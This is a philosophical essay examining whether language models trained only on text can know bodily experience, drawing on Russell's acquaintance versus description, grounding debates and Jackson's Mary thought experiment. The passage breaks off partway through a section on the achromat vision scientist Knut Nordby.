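# Acquaintance, description and what language models can know of bodily experience

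## The argument from text and Russell's two kinds of knowledge

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write by processing an enormous amount of text. That text comes ultimately from people with bodies, who have burned their fingers, gone hungry, learned to swim and sat through toothache, and have written about all of it. A model has done none of these things, yet it can discuss them fluently and often accurately. Some people conclude that it must have learned what bodily life is like, because a model trained on text written by embodied people acquires the content of their bodily experience. I will call this the *second-hand embodiment argument*.

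Critics usually use a distinction that the British philosopher Bertrand Russell drew before the First World War. *Acquaintance* is direct awareness of a thing or quality that does not depend on inference or on knowing truths about it. Someone with toothache is acquainted with the ache. *Knowledge by description* is knowing a thing only as whatever fits a certain description, as most people know the deepest point of the ocean. The critics say that text supplies only descriptions, and so provides neither the ache nor the skill of swimming.

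### The premises

In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. People with bodies write text, and what they undergo shapes what they write.
2. Their words, and the patterns among those words, carry the content of that experience.
3. A model that learns to predict the text extracts that content.
4. So the model knows embodied life without having a body.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute. The argument depends mostly on premise 2, where "content" can mean two things. The sentence "the water was so cold that my hands stopped working" conveys the facts that cold water numbs hands and that numb hands cannot grip. A reader can collect thousands of such facts. It is less clear whether the sentence also conveys how the cold felt. If "content" means the facts, all three premises are plausible, but the conclusion amounts to little more than the claim that the model knows a lot about bodies. If it means the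 feeling, the conclusion is remarkable, but premise 2 badly needs a defence.

There is also a gap between premise 3 and the conclusion. A diary carries content too, but nobody thinks it knows anything. The argument needs an account of what a system must do with content to count as knowing.

### How a text-trained model learns

A *text-trained model* is a language model that has learned from written text alone, without images, sound or a body. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, write this as P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁). The training procedure compares the prediction with the token the writer used, and the penalty is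 the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Suppose the text reads "she burned her hand on the" and the next word is "stove". If the model gave "stove" a probability of 2 per cent, the penalty is about 3.9; at 60 per cent, it is about 0.5. The procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over hundreds of billions of words or more. Tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, without anyone separately teaching the model facts such as that stoves are hot.

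Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) observe in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that current systems increasingly handle images, sound and video as well as text. The text-only model is still the clean test case, because when a model has also processed a million photographs of sunsets, nobody can say whether its competence with "red" came through words.

### The world's imprint on text

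In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière defend part of the argument. They begin with a puzzle from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who asked in 1990 whether anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone, since every entry leads only to more characters. Harnad thought the AI programs of his day had the same problem, because they manipulated symbols that nothing connected to the world. Language models compute with vectors instead of symbols, but the vectors come from text, so the worry applies to them too.

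*Grounding* is whatever connects a word or an internal state to the thing in the world that it is about. Other writers use the term more loosely, and Coelho Mollo and Millière count five senses in the literature, including sensorimotor grounding, which ties a representation to sensing and bodily movement. They think only referential grounding, the connection to the thing itself, decides whether a model's states mean anything. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees but considers the problem still unsolved.

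The 2026 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* sets two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must stand in a suitable causal relation to something in the world, so that it carries information about that thing, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. Smoke meets only the first condition, because it carries information about fire but was not selected to do so. Cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges meet both. Evolution kept them because detecting edges helped animals, just as it kept hearts because they pump blood. Having a function also makes error possible. For example, these cells can misrepresent by firing at the illusory outline of a Kanizsa triangle, where there is no edge.

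Text-trained models meet the causal condition indirectly, through human writers. Text bears the "imprint" of the world, as Coelho Mollo and Millière put it. Caesar's "veni, vidi, vici" lists events in the order in which they happened, and patterns in which words occur together reflect the structure of what people are describing. People also depend on others for many of their connections to the world. Most have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it by relying on *testimony*, which is what others tell them in speech or writing. A text-trained model is connected to uranium through the same chain of testimony.

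The selection condition is harder to meet. Training a model to predict the next token seems to select for skill with words, regardless of what the world is like. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer mainly by pointing to fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Human workers rank the model's answers by norms that include truthfulness, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the language model is then trained to give answers that the second model predicts will rank highly. This training preserves internal states that help the language model give true answers because those states carry information about the world.

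Gomes and Shyam suggest, more tentatively, that prediction alone may be enough in some tightly constrained domains. They describe an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The trained model made legal moves 99.99 per cent of the time, against 6.71 per cent for an untrained version. Li and colleagues found a representation of the board inside the model, and when they altered that representation, the model's moves changed.

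This argument makes a decent case that a text-trained model can have internal states about burns and hunger, but its appeal to fine-tuning is weaker for burns than for boiling points. A rater can check a stated boiling point by looking it up or measuring it. When comparing two descriptions of a burn, even a rater who has been burned can only reward the better wording, so the model gets better at wording.

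In their later summary for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that having states with content does not entail having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. They also raise the possibility that a model's contents are partly or wholly "alien", because a model may track whatever helps it predict without dividing the world up as people do. If that is right, premise 3 fails because the model would be extracting content from the text, but not the content that people put there.

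Coelho Mollo and Millière do offer the defender of premise 2 one useful example, a model trained on recordings of human sensory and motor signals. They deny that such recordings alone would secure reference, but the recordings would hold much more information about the world than text does, and they treat this difference as one of degree. A defender can then say that text is also a recording of bodily life, though a poor one. This reply works for information, but it leaves open whether a perfect recording of the signals from a burning hand would contain the pain.

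### "Epistemic parasitism"

Floridi and colleagues accept much of the causal story but draw the opposite conclusion. A person who writes "snow is white" has typically seen snow and felt its cold. A person who understands "grasp" has held things and adjusted their grip. People are also accountable to one another for what they assert and must give reasons when challenged. These experiences and obligations connect human words to the world. A language model has neither and works on text that people have already connected to the world, which Floridi and colleagues call "epistemic parasitism".

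They illustrate the point with a diagram in which H stands for the situations of human inquirers and W for the ways the world might be. An arrow from H to W stands for experience, such as looking at the snow. The model's route goes from a prompt to tokens to an output, and never includes the experience arrow. Even the last step, reading the output as a claim about the world, is taken by the human user. The model inherits the structure that people gave the text, but "inheritance is not possession". They respond only briefly to Coelho Mollo and Millière's proposal, saying that if some internal state of a model does track the world, it does so through the grounding already in the text.

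Both sides agree that a language model's connection to the world runs through people. Much of their dispute is over whether a borrowed connection counts. Coelho Mollo and Millière had already separated the question of how a state gets its meaning from the question of whether it has any. The example of uranium is a real difficulty for anyone who thinks a borrowed connection doesn't count. If borrowing disqualified a thought, we would have to rule out a good deal of scientific thought and nearly all thought about history.

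Floridi and colleagues argue that neither cameras nor robots bring a system any closer to the world, because a photograph is a representation that people made with a device and a robot processes sensor data. But a human brain also processes signals from the retina, so processing signals cannot be what disqualifies the robot. They say the robot lacks "experiential access". If the objection depends on experience, it works much better against the conclusion that a model can know embodied life than against the claim that its words refer to anything. They allow that it remains contentious whether much richer contact between machine and world could one day amount to grounding.

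One concession from the other side helps them. Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that a text-trained model depends entirely on other people's contact with the world, and that this is a substantial difference from the biological case. A person who has never encountered uranium has still encountered metal, weight and warmth. Russell had a theory of why this difference should matter.

### Russell's distinction

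Russell set out the distinction between the two kinds of knowledge in a 1910–11 paper, *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description*, and again in a chapter of the same title in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). He starts with the colour of his table. He can say that it is brown and rather dark, and each remark adds a truth about the colour, but neither makes him know the colour itself any better than he did when he saw it.

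Russell thought that he might be dreaming the table, but that he could not doubt the brown color, smoothness and hardness he was aware of, which he called sense-data. He knew the table only by description, as the physical object that causes those sense-data.

By a definite description Russell means a phrase of the form "the so-and-so". His analysis of sentences containing such phrases is one of the best-known pieces of twentieth-century logic. "The F is G" means: there is exactly one F, and it is G. In symbols,

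∃x[∀y(Fy ↔ y = x) ∧ Gx].

On Russell's analysis, "the first Chancellor of the German Empire was an astute diplomatist" means that exactly one person was first Chancellor of the German Empire, and that person was an astute diplomatist. That person was Otto von Bismarck, but he does not occur in the analysis. Someone can understand the sentence, believe it and know it to be true without having had any contact with him.

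Russell then asks how different people think about Bismarck. If people are acquainted with themselves, Bismarck could use his name to refer directly to himself, and he would be part of his own judgement that he was an astute diplomatist. A friend who had met him was acquainted with certain sights and sounds, which he connected with Bismarck's body, and thought of Bismarck as the man behind them. So even the friend had only a description, though a close one. Later readers think of Bismarck through "some more or less vague mass of historical knowledge", or simply as the first Chancellor of the German Empire. Their description must still connect to something they are acquainted with, or they could know nothing of him beyond what follows logically from it. That connection is usually "a testimony heard or read".

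Readers cannot make the judgement that Bismarck could make about himself, which has him as a constituent, though they would like to. They can describe that judgement and know that it is true. A friend and a historian can therefore talk to each other about Bismarck with quite different descriptions in mind, because both are aiming at the same truth about the same man. "The most long-lived of men" is even further removed from acquaintance. There must have been such a man, but nobody can say anything about him that the phrase does not already imply.

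Knowledge by description may not be knowledge of the *thing* at all. Bar-Elli (1989), in *Acquaintance, knowledge and description in Russell*, points out that Russell introduces it as a way of knowing objects but then analyses it as knowledge of a proposition. Knowing the President of the United States is surely more than knowing that the country has exactly one. Bar-Elli separates two readings of "M knows that the first Chancellor was an astute diplomatist". On the first, M knows that there was exactly one first Chancellor and that he was astute. On the second, there was exactly one first Chancellor, and M knows *of him* that he was astute. "The model knows that a burn throbs" is ambiguous in the same way. It may mean that the model knows a fact, or it may suggest that the model knows the throbbing itself.

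Russell's list of what people are acquainted with is longer than one might guess:

- sense-data, such as a colour or a noise
- things remembered, which he counts as still immediately present to the mind, only as past
- the contents of one's own mind, such as a desire for food or a feeling of pain
- universals, the general qualities and relations that many things can share, such as yellow, resemblance or *before*
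- probably, though not certainly, oneself

Russell's list of things we know by acquaintance excludes physical objects and other people's minds, so a human reader is not acquainted with a writer's toothache either. But Russell holds that people are acquainted with their own thoughts and feelings, and that they could not imagine anyone else's without this. A reader who has had a toothache can take the one described in a memoir to be the same sort of thing, whereas a model trained only on text has had no toothache to relate it to.

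This rests on what Russell calls his fundamental principle, that any proposition we can understand consists entirely of constituents with which we are acquainted. He argues that nobody can judge or suppose something without knowing what it is about. In the 1910–11 paper he treats a judgement as a relation between a mind and several things. A mind that judges that A loves B is related to A, to loving and to B, and must be acquainted with each of them. When we are not acquainted with something, such as Julius Caesar, the judgement must instead contain a description made up of things with which we are acquainted.

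Russell thought the chief importance of description was that it lets us get beyond our own experience. The principle only limits what descriptions can be made from. A person can think about things she has never experienced, provided she can describe them in terms of things she knows by acquaintance.

### What could play that part for a model?

Words are the obvious candidate for something a language model is acquainted with. Russell mentions that one may think of Caesar merely as "the man whose name was *Julius Caesar*", where the name is "a noise or shape with which we are acquainted". Perhaps tokens play the same role for the model, and it could then think of red as the quality that people call "red". Philosophers call such a concept deferential because it relies on other people to fix what it applies to, and plenty of ordinary human concepts are deferential. But "the quality that people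 call 'red'" also contains the concepts *quality*, *people* and *call*, which the model needs to get from somewhere too. If it gets them from further descriptions, it faces the problem of Harnad's dictionary, where words are defined only by other words.

Relations look more promising. *Before* is on Russell's list, and tokens precede, resemble and differ from one another. So text contains instances of some universals but only the names of others. Coelho Mollo and Millière say something similar about words such as "and" and "or", whose meaning lies wholly in how they relate sentences to each other, and which a model could learn from text as completely as anyone could. A model might learn a fair amount about logic and order this way, but text contains no instances of yellow. Russell thought people become aware of yellow in general by seeing enough yellow things. The model has only a description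 of yellow through its relations to other colours, and how far such *structural knowledge* goes is a hard question.

A third candidate is the model's own internal states. People are acquainted with their desires, so a model might likewise be acquainted with its vectors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance vs. Description* defines acquaintance as a form of awareness that does not consist in representing anything, and as a real relation, which cannot hold unless its object exists. A vector that carries information about heat is a representation, so it cannot amount to acquaintance with heat, however good the information is. The model could be acquainted with the vector itself only if it is aware of something, and nothing in the way it learns settles whether it is. Russell chose the word "acquaintance" partly to stress that there must be a subject who is acquainted.

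Russell's principle, taken in full, implies that if a text-trained model is aware of nothing, it understands neither statements about toothache nor the statement that seven is a prime number. This goes far beyond the critics' original complaint, which was about bodies. They could instead hold that understanding words for experiences takes experience, while understanding arithmetic may not. That would preserve their complaint, but they would have to give up Russell's claim that the principle holds for every proposition.

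### Does anyone have direct acquaintance?

A defender of the second-hand embodiment argument can attack the distinction by arguing that people may have no direct access to anything either, in which case a model lacks nothing that they have. Gomes and Shyam come close to saying this. They are responding to a parable by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which a clever octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to predict the islanders' messages but, they argue, never learns what the messages mean. Gomes and Shyam ask how the octopus's access to dry land differs from a human being's access to viruses or quarks. Nobody perceives a quark, and physicists study quarks by looking at numbers and graphs on a screen.

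They draw on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that evidence is knowledge that someone uses to successfully infer more knowledge. Tycho Brahe observed the planets, Kepler inferred from the observations that planets move in ellipses, and Newton inferred a law of force from Kepler's result. Kepler's law was evidence for Newton, although nobody had seen it. People also don't need to remember the experience that gave them their knowledge. Bird remembers that lead melts at 327.5°C but has forgotten how he learned it. He also thinks that reliable machines could in principle do everything that human senses do in science. If so, a model could have knowledge of the world from text, provided the process connecting its states with the facts is reliable.

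The argument from text makes a strong case for knowledge of facts, but the comparison with quarks proves less than it seems to. A physicist who has never seen a quark still sees the graph, and Russell required contact only with something, not with the quark itself. The octopus also meets that requirement, since it has eyes, arms and a sea to use them in, whereas a text-trained model has only the equivalent of the octopus's cable. The melting point of lead is also a convenient example, because a number can be remembered in full after the experience behind it has faded. Someone who remembers that a medicine was bitter but can no longer recall the taste has kept a fact but lost something else.

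In the mid-twentieth century, the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars made a more radical attack, aimed at foundationalism. This is the view that some beliefs have justification that does not come from other beliefs, and that all the others rest on these. On the classical version, acquaintance supplies the foundations. Sellars called the idea that experience simply gives us such foundations a myth, and his followers turned the criticism into a dilemma. If being aware of a pain already involves judging it to be a pain, that judgement needs its own justification and so cannot be a foundation. If the awareness involves no judgement, it is hard to see how it could support one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description* quotes Donald Davidson's statement of the thought behind this second option: "nothing can count as a reason for holding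 a belief except another belief".

Most present-day foundationalists accept that acquaintance involves no judgement but deny that this makes it useless. Richard Fumerton gives the clearest reply. On his account, I know by acquaintance that I am in pain when I am acquainted with the pain, my thought that I am in pain, and the correspondence between the two. Acquaintance with the pain alone would not justify the thought, but when I am acquainted with all three, he holds, no further justification is needed. Laurence BonJour, who had himself pressed the dilemma in the 1970s and 1980s, later came to a similar view, except that for him recognising the correspondence *is* a judgement, and critics have asked what justifies it. Fumerton avoids this question by treating awareness of the correspondence as another case of acquaintance. His account therefore depends on a relation he says nobody can define,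 and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that a concept one philosopher treats as basic can be a complete mystery to another.

Acquaintance also gives us less knowledge than Russell supposed. When someone sees a hen with 48 speckles on one side, all 48 may be present in the experience, yet few people could tell it from an experience of 47. Fumerton can say that the viewer is not acquainted with the fit between the experience and the thought "48". That seems right, but it means that a person can have an experience without thereby knowing everything about it.

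Even if Sellars is right, this does little to support the second-hand embodiment argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes being acquainted with a pain from knowing by acquaintance that one is in pain. A fish or a worm might be acquainted with its pain but unable to know that it is in pain, because it forms no beliefs. Sellars's dilemma is about how experience could justify a belief, and it gives no reason to doubt that people feel pain. A person who has to infer everything she believes about her burned hand still feels it hurt. The argument's defender still needs to show that feeling this pain makes no difference to what she knows, or that text supplies the feeling.

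Gomes and Shyam do not try to show either. They write that their case applies mainly to knowledge that can be stated in declarative sentences. They concede that current language models may lack "experiential or embodied understanding" and that a model does not know how to ride a bicycle. This concession is sensible, but it abandons most of what their conclusion was supposed to establish.

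## Mary leaves the black-and-white room

Gomes and Shyam's concession depends on the assumption that a thinker could have all the facts about an experience and still lack something. Philosophers have argued about that assumption for more than forty years, mostly through a story the philosopher Frank Jackson told in *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982). Mary is a brilliant scientist, specialising in the neurophysiology of vision, who has to study the world from a black-and-white room through a black-and-white television monitor. She finds out which combinations of wavelengths from the sky stimulate the retina, and how this leads, through the nervous system and the vocal cords, to someone's saying "The sky is blue". Eventually she has all the physical information about what happens when people see the sky or a ripe tomato. Jackson asks whether she learns anything when she leaves the room or someone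 gives her a colour television.

Jackson thought it obvious that Mary learns something when she leaves the room. In *What Mary Didn't Know* (1986), he says more explicitly that she already knows everything in completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, plus all the causal and functional facts that follow from it. He says she still won't say "ho, hum" when she sees something red.

Fred, a less famous character in the 1982 paper, is in some ways closer than Mary to the case of text. He sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups, and if someone shuffles them while he is blindfolded, he can then sort them into the same two groups again. He sees two colours, red₁ and red₂, where everyone else sees red, and to him they are as different as yellow and blue. He has tried to teach his friends the difference and failed. Scientists could discover how his eyes separate the wavelengths, but Jackson says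 that this would not tell us what the extra colour is like. Everyone with ordinary eyes is in a language model's position here, because they can listen to Fred for as long as they like, and even memorise which tomatoes he calls red₁, without finding out what he sees.

The idea is older than Jackson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* quotes the British philosopher C. D. Broad, who in 1925 imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability and the power to perceive atoms. The archangel could work out what ammonia does to the lining of the nose but not how it smells, "unless someone told him so or he had smelled it for himself". The first half of that exception, which Broad passes over quickly, is the half that matters for a language model, because people have told it many times that ammonia has a sharp, choking smell. The model therefore knows that ammonia has a smell,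 but it is an open question what else it learned from being told.

### One story, two conclusions

Jackson's target was physicalism, the view that the world is entirely physical. His 1986 version of the argument runs:

1. Before her release, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people.
2. Her knowledge of other people is still incomplete at that point, since she discovers something more about them once she is out.
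3. So there are truths about other people that the physicalist account leaves out.

Jackson claims only that Mary does not know what seeing red is like, not that she could not imagine it. She could not fill this gap by reasoning further from what she already knows. When she leaves the room, she learns that other people's experiences had a feature all along that she was unaware of. Jackson sees this as the problem for physicalism, since it is no surprise that she knew nothing of her own experience of red before she had one.

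The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two claims in the argument. The weaker claim is that Mary lacks some knowledge about colour vision while she is in her room. The stronger claim is that there are non-physical facts about colour vision. The weaker does not imply the stronger, because a person can lack knowledge without missing any fact. For example, John is in Amsterdam, but he has forgotten that he is John and thinks he is in Venice. He may still know that John is in Amsterdam. When he realises "I am in Amsterdam", he gains knowledge, but many philosophers would say that he already knew the fact in another way.

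Only the claim about knowledge bears on text-trained models. According to the second-hand embodiment argument, a model *knows* bodily life, so a gap in its knowledge counts against the argument whether or not physicalism is true. Even if what Mary learns concerns a purely physical process in the brain, she didn't know it in that way while she was in the room. A physicalist can therefore reject the second-hand embodiment argument on these grounds.

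There is another reason to set physicalism aside. Jackson limits Mary's lessons to physical facts because physicalism is his target, whereas a model's training text is full of people describing how things feel. In 1985 the philosopher Paul Churchland raised a similar case for a different purpose. He imagined a dualist, who believes that experiences have non-physical qualities, lecturing Mary about those qualities over her black-and-white television. He argued that it would seem just as plausible that she learns something on her release, so if Jackson's argument refutes physicalism, it refutes dualism too. Jackson replied that the lectures would tell her some things about the qualities, for instance that the one we call yellow differs from the one we call blue nearly as much as white differs from black. But he saw no reason to suppose that they would tell her everything.

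This lets Jackson avoid Churchland's objection, but it also counts against the second-hand embodiment argument. Mary with the lectures is about the closest the story comes to a text-trained model, and the lectures do not weaken the intuition that she still has something to learn. This is only an intuition, however, and Jackson admits that he cannot prove she gains factual knowledge.

### What kind of thing could she learn?

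*Knowing What It Is Like*, a short book on this kind of knowledge, starts from two plausible ideas that are in tension. The first is that you must have had an experience to know what it is like. The second is that you must know the answer to the question "What is it like?" If there is an answer, it is puzzling that people who have had the experience can't simply tell it to those who haven't.

The phrase "what it is like" also covers two different advances in knowledge, which the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin separates with a story about Marianna. Like Mary, Marianna grows up without seeing colour. Before her full release, she sees abstract paintings and painted furniture, but nothing whose colour she could guess from her studies. Someone then shows her a red, a blue, a green and a yellow slide. She can wonder which of them matches the sky as other people see it, and she may guess wrong,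 because she has seen the colours but hasn't learned which things have them. A text-trained model is in the opposite position, since it knows that people call the sky blue and tomatoes red but has never seen either colour.

#### A new fact

In 1982 Jackson held that Mary learns a fact about *qualia*, the felt qualities of experience, such as the hurtfulness of pain. He also argued that these qualities might have no effect on the physical world. In a Western, the projector and film produce both the image of Lee Marvin's fist and the image of John Wayne's head going back, though the first seems to cause the second. Jackson says that events in the brain may likewise produce both the hurtfulness of pain and the cry it seems to cause.

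If qualia have no physical effects, the second-hand embodiment argument fails at the premise that looked safest, that what people undergo shapes what they write. Nobody would ever have written a word because of how a burn felt, though text might still vary with feelings, since both would have the same cause. But if qualia made no difference to what Jackson typed, it is hard to see how his own paper could express knowledge of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers regard this as the most serious problem for views like his.

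Jackson eventually changed sides. "Although I once dissented from the majority, I have capitulated," he writes in *Mind and Illusion*. He now thinks the error lies in treating redness as a property of the experience. On his view, an experience of red represents something as red, and it no more needs to contain redness than a belief in fairies needs a fairy. He thinks the mistake is tempting because of how colour vision works. It may have evolved to pick out food from forest by very complicated optical patterns, but it delivers the result at a glance. Colour therefore seems like a simple feature on the surface of things, and since no physical feature is like that, people conclude that colour must be non-physical. Mary may well conclude this too, but she would be wrong to think that she had learned something new about how things are. In *Postscript on Qualia*, Jackson maintains this even if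 science reveals little of the world's intrinsic nature.

On Jackson's later view, Mary does end up in a new kind of state. A sentence can describe a shirt as red without specifying its size or position, whereas a visual experience of the colour also includes some shape and location. In Jackson's example, you read about a goal in a football match and picture it. To do so, you have to supply the colour of the shirt, the size of the player and the path of the ball, most of which the text leaves out. A language model's internal states are not sentences, and they may well bind such details together more tightly than the text does. But Jackson also requires that the state represent things immediately, as acting on the perceiver here and now, and reading about a goal does not meet that requirement.

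#### New abilities

Jackson ends *Mind and Illusion* by agreeing with Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis, whom he had once opposed, that Mary gains abilities. For Nemirow, knowing what an experience is like is knowing how to imagine having it. Lewis's example in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983) is Vegemite, an Australian yeast spread. Someone who has tasted it can recognise the taste, imagine it, and predict by imagining whether he would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. In *What Experience Teaches* (1988), Lewis lists the abilities as remembering, imagining and recognising. He thinks it is unsurprising that lessons cannot teach them.

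Lewis denies that someone who gains these abilities gains information. Schwarz, in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, warns that most readers misunderstand this because they miss what Lewis means by "information". In the *Postscript*, gaining information means ruling out a possibility that had been open. Mary in her room has already ruled out every possibility except the actual one, so on this view she gains no information by seeing colour. Whether know-how is a kind of factual knowledge is a separate dispute.

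The *Postscript* ends with a machine much like a language model. Lewis imagines a "smart data bank" that stores what people tell it, reasons with it and answers questions. He then adds a second device, which makes a template of any pattern it is exposed to and uses the template to recognise that pattern later. A machine with both parts, "rather like a clock radio", need not be able to make a template from a description alone. If it has a full description of a pattern but no template, it lacks the ability to recognise the pattern but does not lack any information about it. It gains the ability when it is exposed to the pattern.

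A text-trained model resembles the data bank. It can name Vegemite if given enough clues, and from the thousands of complaints it has read it can predict fairly well who will refuse more, but it doesn't do so by imagining the taste. Lewis says only that such a machine *need not* be able to turn descriptions into templates, however, which leaves room to defend the model. Some other machine might be able to, and on his view it would then need nothing more to know what Vegemite tastes like. Of the views on which Mary gains something, Lewis's is the most favorable to the second-hand embodiment argument.

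Jackson objected in 1986 that Mary might remember a lecture on scepticism and start to worry whether other people's experiences of tomatoes are like hers. She wouldn't be worrying about her abilities, which stay the same throughout. The objection has some force, but Marianna's story suggests a reply. Mary may be worrying about which experience other people have when they see tomatoes, and that is a separate question from what red is like.

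Earl Conee has a better counterexample. Martha is very good at visualising shades that lie between shades she has seen. She has never seen cherry red, but someone tells her that it lies midway between burgundy red and fire red, both of which she has seen. She now has the ability to imagine cherry red, but Conee says she does not know what it is like until she uses that ability. Other critics complain that the ability hypothesis gets the explanation backwards. They say people can recognise an experience of red by how it feels *because* they know what it is like. *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* adds that if the abilities depend on a more basic kind of knowledge, we still have to ask whether that knowledge is factual, which was the original question about Mary.

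This last objection seems the strongest to me, though it does not show that the abilities are unimportant. Martha's case also shows how much a person can imagine from a description when they have relevant experience to start from, in her case of burgundy and fire red.

#### Acquaintance with a quality she already knew about

In 1994, Conee revived Russell's term "acquaintance" for a third category of knowledge, separate from both knowledge of facts and abilities. To be acquainted with something is to be familiar with it as directly as a person can be, and the most direct way to know the quality of an experience is to have the experience. On his view, Mary could know all about the quality of seeing red while still in her room, including when other people's experiences have it. When she sees red herself, she becomes acquainted with that quality but learns no new fact.

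The view that Mary gains acquaintance with red rather than new facts fits the critics' complaint about text well, since it allows a model to be right about every statement concerning toothache and still lack what any sufferer has. The main difficulty is the claim that Mary already knew all about the quality. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a defender of Jackson's early argument can reply that nobody knows that an experience has this quality without being acquainted with it. Acquaintance would then bring factual knowledge with it. Russell's treatment of Bismarck suggests a middle position, in which Mary knew truths about the look of red, but only through descriptions that happen to pick it out, as historians know truths about Bismarck.

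#### An old fact under a new concept

Most physicalists who discuss Mary say that she comes to know an old fact in a new way. A person can know that the morning star is a planet without knowing that the evening star is, although both are Venus. Similarly, Mary knew about a certain physical property of people's experiences under its scientific description. Now she can also think of it through a *phenomenal concept*, a concept of an experience in terms of how it feels. John Perry compares her discovery, "so having blue experiences is like *this*", with learning that today is Sunday. On the usual version of this view, only someone who has had the experience can have the concept, though some philosophers dispute that.

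The comparison with Venus raises a problem for the physicalist. People pick out the planet by two different properties, that it appears in the morning and that it appears in the evening. If Mary's new concept works like that, it picks out the experience by some further property, presumably how it feels, and the physicalist has to account for that property too. If she instead just points inwardly at the experience, with no further property involved, it is hard to see why her discovery should be such a big one. *Acquaintance, Parsimony, and Epiphenomenalism* compares her to a visitor to the Vatican, who can now point and say "The Pope lives there" but has not learned very much.

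The first half of this dilemma matters only to physicalists, but the second half also matters for language models. If pointing is all that Mary gains, a model that has never felt pain is missing about as much as someone who has never been to Rome, which few people who have had toothache will believe.

#### Nothing, if she really knew everything

Daniel Dennett rejects the intuition that Mary learns something when she first sees colour. In a passage that Johann (2010) reproduces, he complains that nobody follows the thought experiment's instructions. Complete physical knowledge is too immense to imagine, so readers imagine only that Mary knows a great deal, perhaps everything that anyone knows today. He agrees that such a person would learn something. In his version, Mary's captors show her a bright blue banana as her first coloured object, and she recognises the trick at once. She knows that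 bananas are yellow, and she can tell from her own reactions that this one is blue, because she had worked out in advance exactly how each colour would affect her nervous system.

Even if Dennett is right that she could do this, it doesn't follow that she learned nothing. When Mary looks at the banana and concludes that this must be blue, she may be forming a new concept of blue, and with it new beliefs about what causes such experiences. Being able to identify a colour on sight is also different from knowing beforehand how it would look. Dennett could reply that, with knowledge as complete as hers, there would be no difference. He and his critics would then have little to appeal to except their opposing intuitions about a person whose knowledge nobody can imagine.

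Dennett's argument would not help a text-trained model much. He considers even all of today's neuroscience a tiny fraction of what Mary knows, and the model has only the part of it that people have written down. Mary also recognizes her captors' banana trick by noticing her own reactions to the banana, and a model without eyes has no such reactions.

| What Mary gains | What a text-trained model would lack | Could more text supply it? |
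|---|---|---|
| A new fact | A truth about how other people's experiences feel | No, on Jackson's early view |
| Abilities | The power to recognise, remember and imagine the experience | Only if the model can turn descriptions into templates |
| Acquaintance | Direct familiarity with the quality, though it may know every truth about it | No |
| An old fact under a new concept | A way of thinking of the experience in terms of how it feels | No, if having the concept requires having had the experience |
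| Nothing | Most of the physical facts, and a visual system on which to test them | Only the facts |

According to the answers in terms of abilities, acquaintance and new concepts, someone could know every physical fact about colour vision and still lack something that people normally get by seeing colours. So critics of the second-hand embodiment argument don't need to settle which of these answers is right.

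### How far the comparison holds

Mary is an imperfect analogy for a text-trained model, though, because she has been able to see all her life. She has seen black, white and many greys, and has presumably also tasted food and felt pain. When the dualist tells her that yellow differs from blue nearly as much as white differs from black, she can use the difference she has seen between white and black to get some idea of the difference between yellow and blue. The model receives the same sentence but has seen none of these colours, so it can't draw on experience in this way.

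*Knowing what it's like* (2023), a paper in *Philosophical Perspectives*, argues that David Lewis had some knowledge of what Vegemite is like even though he never tasted it, because such knowledge ranges from approximate to exact. That sounds right. Lewis had presumably tasted salt, and a friend's description could have given him a rough idea of the taste. Seeing greys might likewise give Mary a rough idea of colour. It does not follow that a model has a lesser degree of the same knowledge, since all these approximations are built out of other experiences.

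The comparison also understates the range of a model's reading, which includes memoirs, poems and restaurant reviews, whereas Mary, as Jackson describes her, gets only the science. But it overstates how complete the model's knowledge is, because Mary knows all of the science. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *There's Something About Mary* doubts whether that is coherent, because the actual physical facts presumably rule out a scientist who knows all of them. This doubt doesn't apply to a model, which has only what people wrote, including their mistakes. If nobody has described some detail of colour vision, the model can at best infer it.

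The biggest difference between Mary and a language model is that Mary can leave the room. The thought experiment is supposed to show what she lacked by comparing her before and after she leaves, and nobody doubts that she will experience red once she is outside. Connecting a camera to a language model would change what it could do, but we could not assume that anything then looked red to it. Mary's story can therefore show that descriptions were not enough for her, but not that a model needs only one new sensation to catch up with her.

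### A colour scientist who saw no colour

Mary has a real counterpart in Knut Nordby, though unlike her he never came to see colour. Nordby, born in Oslo in 1942, was a complete achromat, a person with no colour vision. As far as anyone could determine, his retinas had no working cones, the cells that colour vision depends on, and he saw only with the rods that most people rely on in dim light. After a doctorate on hearing he became a vision scientist, and colleagues studied his eyes for years. In *Vision in a Complete Achromat* he says that he had a thorough theoretical knowledge of the physics of colour and of how the eye's receptors respond to it, but that neither this nor what art history had taught him about the meanings of colours helped him understand "the true nature of colours".

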